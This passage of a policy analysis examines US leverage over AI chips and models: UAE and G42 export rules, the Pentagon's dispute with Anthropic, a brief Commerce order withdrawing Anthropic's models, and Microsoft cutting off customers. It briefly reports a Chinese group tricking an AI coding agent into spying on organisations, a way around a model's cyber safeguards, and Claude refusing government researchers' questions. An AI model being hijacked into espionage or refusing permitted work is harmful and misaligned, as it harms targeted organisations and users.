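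G42 (2025) said it would govern the chips with its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under US guidelines. In February 2026, the company announced plans for another system that would track chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the plan at a congressional hearing and called it a possible model for other companies. G42 volunteered this extra monitoring three months after its approval, which makes sense if it expected to need further approvals.

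Helberg also told the committee that the UAE had "worked to address" American concerns about transactions involving China. If true, that would be evidence of continuing influence, but he gave no examples and was defending the administration's policy.

### The July 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 changed the UAE's status across the US export control system. BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and a similar group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and into Group A:5 with the United States' closest export control partners.

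BIS was not enforcing its worldwide chip licence requirement for countries in A:5, so moving the UAE into that group would by itself have let anyone there buy advanced chips without a licence. To prevent this, BIS wrote an exception that kept the requirement for the UAE, and it published a list of approved recipients. The table shows how the Federal Register notice treats each group.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
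|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Eligible | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence | Not eligible | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not eligible | None |
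| Other companies, unless BIS approves them | Licence needed | Not eligible | None |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Because BIS approves companies one by one, it can withhold chips from one without the awkwardness of demoting the UAE, a military partner.

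BIS's reasons for the change included Emirati investment, trade and improved export controls. The newest was the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*.

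The UAE does not seem to have joined the war to get chips. Its officials first lobbied Washington against attacking Iran, and they changed their position after Iranian drones struck their country. Once the war had started, they went to the White House to ask again for better export status, pointing out that India's had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner. The United States therefore rewarded something the UAE had already done for its own reasons. The reward may still influence other governments deciding whether to help in a future conflict.

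Being a good partner in the war also does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal.

### How the expiry date works

The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. BIS wrote that the approval would "automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless the agency gave notice otherwise. If the two have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.

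An expiry date means the licence holder has to seek renewal to keep its access, whereas the government would have to act to end a permanent approval. Suppose BIS had approved G42 permanently and later wanted a concession from it. Officials would have had to write a new rule against the leading company of a wartime partner, and G42 might reasonably have doubted that they would. If G42 put the chance of losing access at 0.2 after a refusal and 0.1 after compliance, the largest concession worth making would be (0.2 − 0.1) × (10 − 4) = 0.6, using the earlier values of 10 for access and 4 for its best substitute.

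If the approval has an expiry date, officials can end G42's access by doing nothing. If that raises the chance of a cut-off after a refusal to 0.8, the largest concession G42 would make rises to 4.2. But if G42 thinks it has a 0.5 chance of losing access even after it complies, that concession falls to 1.8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sender might prefer a short approval and why it should renew the approval when the target has done what it asked.

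A company facing such a deadline has a reason to buy as many chips as it can beforehand, since it will keep the ones it has received. The July rule does not limit G42's purchases, but the company needs somewhere to run the chips. According to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), the campus was due to add 200 megawatts in 2026. That is 4 per cent of its planned 5 gigawatts, so most of the chips for the campus will have to arrive after April 2027.

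### What becoming a US company might mean

BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. The demand lacks the clarity that Schelling recommended, but this lets US officials decide later what they will accept.

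The idea may have been an Emirati offer, for which BIS only set a deadline. People who spoke to the Journal said Emirati officials had indicated in the months before the rule that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American owners. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake but had not agreed a deal.

Selling G42 to American owners would still be a large concession. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over the computing power they use. Under American ownership, it would come under the CLOUD Act and might have to disclose its customers' data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of the product. The sale would also be much harder to reverse than a chip approval.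 If the US restricted chips again a year later, Sheikh Tahnoon could not expect to get the company back.

EnterpriseAM reports other explanations for the deadline. US officials may have wanted a chance to reconsider if technology leaked to China, or something to trade for progress on Emirati investments. The administration might also want a stake in G42, as it has taken in companies such as Intel.

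BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, except for transactions that involve only preapproved recipients, as Holland & Knight explain. The remote-access rule of November 2026 left this arrangement in place. In Malaysia, US-based companies in general can avoid the country licence, whereas in the UAE the exemption covers only those that BIS has named.

The approved companies cannot use their status to serve Chinese customers. BIS had said in July that approval would not override its restrictions on particular uses and users, and it put the new limit on computing power for Chinese companies in the same part of the regulations. The limit also applies to chips that G42 has already installed.

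### Saudi Arabia's more limited access

Semafor noted in July 2026 that no other Middle Eastern country has the UAE's new status. The Saudi company Humain received the same initial approval as G42 in November 2025, but Saudi buyers still need licences.

Investment pledges do not explain the difference well. During the crown prince's visit, Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, which Al-Monitor's *US secures 1 trillion Saudi spending commitments spanning nuclear energy* (2025) reports alongside a memorandum on AI and a defence agreement. Humain had also publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. If the pledge and the Huawei promise were enough, Saudi Arabia should have had a strong claim to the same treatment.

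BIS's stated reasons point to the war and the UAE's export control system. G42 had also removed Chinese equipment before Humain existed, and Sheikh Tahnoon had spent years lobbying for chips and had gone into business with the Trump family. With only two countries to compare and several differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

Saudi Arabia also became a major non-NATO ally through the November visit, and the United States offered it F-35 fighter jets. CSIS's *Saudi Arabia’s Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump* asked what Washington had received in exchange. Because the package covered arms, minerals and nuclear energy as well as chips, even a clear Saudi concession would be hard to attribute to the chips.

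### Investment pledges and a Trump family company

The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Fortune (2025) described chip access as tied to the pledge and noted that the country's annual economic output is about $540 billion. Spread evenly, the investment would equal about a quarter of that output each year.

The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In its July 2026 rule, BIS valued Emirati investment at more than $1 trillion, so it was probably counting money the UAE had promised or other kinds of holdings. A pledge this large is easy to announce but takes a long time to verify. It may also be a small concession, because Emirati funds expect a return and would have invested some of the money in American companies anyway.

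The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nevertheless treats the pledge as part of the bargain. When it announced the new rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

Some of the money went to the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the family had recently started. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. MGX, the firm whose licence applications BIS promised to review favourably, had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

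The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said at the hearing that the arrangement "smells like" illegal pay-to-play. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

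No public evidence shows that the UAE got the chips because of the investment. The UAE had asked for them under the Biden administration and had already received some, and the July rule followed a war in which the UAE was a useful partner. But the investment makes the policy harder to interpret, because a president with a private interest might grant access that brings the United States little. It also gives the president's opponents a reason to reverse the decision, which makes the UAE's access less secure.

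### Who had leverage over whom

The US government could withhold chips that the UAE badly wanted and could not get elsewhere in comparable quality. It obtained a break with Chinese suppliers, tighter monitoring and promises of investment, and it may yet obtain American ownership of G42.

The UAE also had things it could withhold. It hosts American military bases, which became more important when the war began, and it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose money if its chip supply stopped. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that the UAE's position is also stronger because permits and a shortage of power hold up data centre construction in the United States. Egan recommends working with the Gulf states on secure data centres while keeping the most advanced training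 in the United States and its closest allies.

The US government seems to have had more leverage while it was still withholding most of the chips. In 2023 and 2024, G42 changed its behaviour while receiving only limited access. In 2026, the UAE asked for better terms after providing military help and received most of them. Those terms are due to expire in April 2027, which preserves some US leverage.

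### Data centres in a war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in response to the American campaign. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and its fire suppression systems also caused water damage. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported US military and intelligence work.

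Washington gave the UAE better access to chips four months after the attacks, even though nobody can move thousands of chips out of range when a war starts. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its planned size, the UAE and the United States will both have more to lose from an attack. The UAE could then ask for air defences to protect American computing power, and the United States could ask for favours in return.

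### Whether the UAE could use the campus as leverage

Brookings compares the risk of host states gaining leverage over the United States to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, although it does not expect AI data centres to become as concentrated. The risk would be greatest with clusters for training leading models, because these take a long time to replace. It also depends on whether an American or a foreign company runs the site. (The charitable arm of Google, one of the eight approved American companies, funds the Brookings project.)

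The Trump administration answers that Americans will stay in control. According to The National (2025), Lutnick said that any advanced data centre in the UAE would have to work with operators approved by the US government, such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An American operator could cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi the same day Washington ordered it to. The requirement for matching data centres in the United States should also limit American dependence on the campus, if the UAE does pay for them.

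The order in which the two sides invest also matters. In the obsolescing bargain, the foreign company pays for the fixed assets, but in Abu Dhabi G42 is building the campus, so the Emirati side is paying for much of what cannot be moved. If the chips stopped coming, it would be left with expensive buildings and power plants that it had much less use for. If the UAE keeps its promise, it will also own data centres in the United States, which the US government could freeze in a dispute.

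The UAE would still have some incentive to seize the chips. In the earlier example, a host that could use a quarter of a foreign company's chips did better after four years by honouring the deal than by seizing them. The draft deal of May 2025 would have given G42 only a fifth of the chips. With the same invented rates of growth and ageing, the host would then get 300 units of computing over four years by honouring the deal, compared with 295 by seizing the chips and maintaining them. A small Emirati share makes it easier for American operators to control the campus, but it also means the UAE has less to lose by taking it over.

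American control is weakest over the chips that G42 buys and runs for itself. The US government can refuse to license replacements, but that would take years to have its full effect, and no American operator could shut the chips down in the meantime. If G42 had American owners, it would have to obey US orders directly, which may be a better reason for the ownership clause than any of the investment promises.

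## United States orders to AI developers

The US government can cut off foreign users of AI more quickly by controlling American developers than by controlling chips. It is also a large customer of theirs, so it can threaten to stop buying from them. It put both kinds of pressure on Anthropic in 2026. In March, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) excluded the company from its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models.

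### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the facts of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use a special version, Claude Gov, for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

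That autumn, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Officials replied that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions.

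Anthropic had few ways to put pressure on the Pentagon. It could not see how the military used Claude Gov, or change or shut down a model after delivering it, so an installed copy was more like downloaded weights than API access. Anthropic could still refuse the new contract, withhold later models and argue its case in public. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated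 it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth's ultimatum had the clear demand and deadline that Schelling recommended for compellence. But Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his decision final. If Anthropic had believed them, it would have had no reason to concede anything after 27 February. The Pentagon was still negotiating in private, and on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

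The pressure did not get the Pentagon the contract term it wanted. Anthropic considered the concession very large, saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It also had many other customers, although Hegseth's wider boycott threatened some of that business. Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

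### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. It found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that the statute in that case did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

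The court also pointed to the government's own behaviour. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it a security risk. In April, they discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public statements. They also doubted that it had harmed the company's reputation much, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly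 risen above $900 billion.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The California court had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident. It said the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem.

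In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests that even a software company's ability to cut off customers who do not pay could count as a supply chain risk. If so, the government would have a legal reason to ban any supplier that can withhold its service.

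On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

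### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

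Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for all customers.

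| Date | Decision | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public | Selected users |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign persons | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | None | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement | The public, from 1 July | No licence needed |

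On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from NVIDIA and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day, and Lutnick spoke regularly with the company.

The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. BIS had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The exemption also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of diversion risk when he withdrew the rest of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

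### The government's security case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials had apparently learned of a way around some of the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to Congress but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global reported. He said the government based it on its own evaluation of the risk.

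In November 2025, the company disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group used a commercial product rather than stolen model weights, so controls on weights alone would not have stopped it.

The case for acting on that Friday is weaker. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It also says that a demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from hostile users, who could switch to another model.

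James Lewis of the think tank CEPA also considers the risk overstated, because at least four other countries have hacking capabilities close to those of the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, was more sympathetic to the government. He told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that powerful models pose real security risks and are difficult to regulate, but he could not tell whether this problem had to be fixed within half a day or there was time to discuss it. The government has not published the assessment that would settle the question.

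Some observers suspected other motives for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the order give little support to the claim about the Pentagon, since none of the published commitments concerned surveillance or autonomous weapons.

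### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

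Lawyers found several parts of this reasoning new. The regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what Fable and Mythos were required for. The Biden administration's rule had covered model weights, which API users never receive. BIS had also advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. The provision on military intelligence covers particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian software engineer and a Chinese intelligence officer.

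Mayer Brown still sees a factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. It suggests the government may have wanted to control their offensive cyber abilities without claiming authority over all AI models. BIS could make that limit explicit by publishing technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models caused concern. McGuire thought there were probably legal ways to regulate API access, but he had not seen the letter.

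An order against running models affects only companies that the US government can reach, so McGuire asked what would happen when an open-weight model became as capable as Mythos. Anyone could download such a model, and many of its developers would be in China. The order also restricted people who build American models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading US laboratories were born abroad.

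Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government over the order on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

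Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. So the judge never decided whether the Commerce Department can control access to a running model. The order lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits need to reach a ruling. The government could send such a letter again without having won the legal argument, because a company that receives one risks prosecution if it waits for a court to rule.

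### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic made three commitments, listed in a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

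Anthropic was already doing some of this. It had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The promise about future models went further by giving officials a role in products that did not exist yet. The details of the protocols are not public, so it is unclear how much Anthropic conceded.

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February but reached an agreement with the Commerce Department in less than three weeks. The compliance condition suggests that Anthropic agreed in June because it had less to lose by agreeing than in February, and more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits that the company considered essential to its purpose, while the Commerce Department wanted more of the security work that the company already favoured. Losing the Pentagon meant losing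 one large customer and perhaps some contractors. The June order took Anthropic's best models away from every customer while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a few partners at first. It had shown the government what the model could do, and officials had asked it to limit the release. It also told the government which partners would take part. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

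The request followed an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI said the staged release would give it time to work with officials on that system. But it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. If OpenAI had refused, it could have received a similar letter and had much less control over when its model would come back.

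In July, Kessler linked the voluntary system to the threat. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

OpenAI's decision is probably the best evidence of leverage in the June episode, because the company changed a product launch without an order. It does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since the company may have shared the government's security concerns or wanted good relations with an administration about to write more rules.

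### Allies lose access too

The June order made no exception for allied governments. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The 26 June exemption helped only US organisations, so allied governments and companies had to wait until Lutnick withdrew the order.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed control over its own AI.

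Washington does not appear to have asked these governments for anything in return for access. The G7 meetings in France, which Lutnick was due to attend the week after he sent the letter, were a good opportunity to do so. Reuters reported that he might speak there with Amodei, who was also due to attend. All three published conditions for lifting the order applied to Anthropic, so an allied government could not have regained access by changing its own policies.

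Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learn from sudden withdrawals that relying on American AI is risky. They point to three competing models that appeared soon after the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls.

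Advanced models take more than a day to train, so at least the Chinese and Brazilian projects must have begun before the order. Their timing shows that competitors saw a chance to attract worried customers, but not that customers switched. Lewis also believes that European and Asian buyers are looking for steadier suppliers, though he gives no figures.

The history of satellite navigation supports the criticism. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough to persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. In the case of Fable, the United States had actually cut off its allies.

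However, a leading AI model needs replacing much sooner than a satellite system, which can keep working for years. The best substitutes are also weaker. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Still, an ally that used Kimi K3 to test its own defences would give up some capability in exchange for a model that Washington could not withdraw.

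### A call for clearer rules

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei had endorsed compulsory pre-release testing in an essay the same month.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for advanced models, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

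With published rules, a company would know which tests its model had to pass, and its foreign customers could estimate how likely they were to lose access. McGuire said the standards for evaluating models under the June executive order were classified, so outsiders cannot make that estimate now.

Rules also take time to write. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only the international side. A law on model releases would therefore still need an emergency procedure for dangers discovered after a launch. It could require officials to give the company written evidence and review the order within a few days. Under that procedure, Anthropic would have had to withdraw its models just as quickly in June, but it would have known what to fix.

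### Leverage, denial or an emergency measure

Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was an attempt at leverage because he named the concession he wanted, set a deadline and threatened punishment if the company refused. The June order seems to have begun more as an emergency measure than as a planned attempt to make Anthropic give something up. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and there is no sign that Lutnick had named a concession that would end the order when he sent the letter.

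The order's stated purpose was to deny the models to foreign military intelligence, and China and Russia could not have regained access by making a concession. But it gave the government leverage over Anthropic once the two began negotiating. The company got its customers back after making promises, and it could lose them again if it broke those promises. Other developers could infer that it was safer to cooperate with the government before a launch.

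The order gave Washington no such leverage over its allies. Washington made no demand of allied governments, so they could not reduce their risk of a cut-off by complying. They lost access, and the United States got nothing in return.

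## Companies that cut off customers

Suppliers of software, cloud computing, AI models and chips can end a customer's access without an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Some have enforced their own terms of service. Others have applied a government's sanctions on the customer, in which case the leverage belongs mainly to the government. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the company would have kept serving the customer if the government had not objected.

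### Applying a government's sanctions

In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions over attempts by the International Criminal Court (ICC) to prosecute Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel. The US government put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list, which bars American companies from dealing with him. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

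Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft did not say who had disconnected him. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would not describe the circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

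Microsoft gave more detail in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, one of its executives, told a UK parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision. An MP objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward replied, then repeated that the court switches its own users on and off.

Both versions can be true if the court closed the account because Microsoft had told it that the sanctions left no alternative. Neither side has published the correspondence that would show whether this happened. Khan lost the account at some point in the fourteen weeks between the sanctions and Quell's report, so he was not cut off overnight. Microsoft made no demands of its own, and probably would have kept serving him if the US government had not acted.

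The United States had sanctioned 17 people by October 2026, and then sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licences issued with that decision. One lets companies continue routine business with the court, such as collecting rent and processing salaries, until 7 April 2027. The State Department said it might adjust that date depending on "meaningful progress" towards meeting US concerns. A separate licence covers cloud services, data storage, cybersecurity and office software, with no stated expiry date.

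The US government therefore set a deadline for the court's ordinary business but not for its cloud services. Peter Harrell, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American technology companies, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. The cloud licence does not cover people under personal sanctions, so Khan still could not use it to get a Microsoft account.

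Microsoft also cut off an Indian company over European sanctions. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned the oil refiner Nayara Energy, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft suspended Nayara's services, including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

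Nayara argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension and turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported. It also asked the Delhi High Court to intervene, saying Microsoft had broken its contract. Rediff (2025), which also publishes news, dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, the day the court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing.

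Nayara described the result as a decision in its favour, but the court closed the case because Microsoft had already restored the services, without ruling on whether the suspension had broken the contract. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft said it was in discussions with European authorities, so the lawsuit may not have been its only reason for restoring them. Nayara got its services back while still under EU sanctions and without giving anything up, so Microsoft evidently had more choice about cutting it off than it had seemed to.

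### Enforcing a company's own terms

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit without any public government order. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August.

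In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article. Microsoft relied on its own business records, which showed how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that the ministry was using AI services. It had not looked at the unit's files, because it does not open customers' content in such investigations. Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept providing cybersecurity to Israel.

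Microsoft took seven weeks from the first article to make its decision. Switching off the subscriptions would have been quick, but establishing what the customer was doing caused most of the delay. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see. A cloud provider with a clear rule and full technical control can therefore still depend on a newspaper to learn that a customer has broken the rule.

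The delay also gave the unit time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon. If so, the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's technology. That would still satisfy Smith's stated aim of keeping Microsoft's services out of it.

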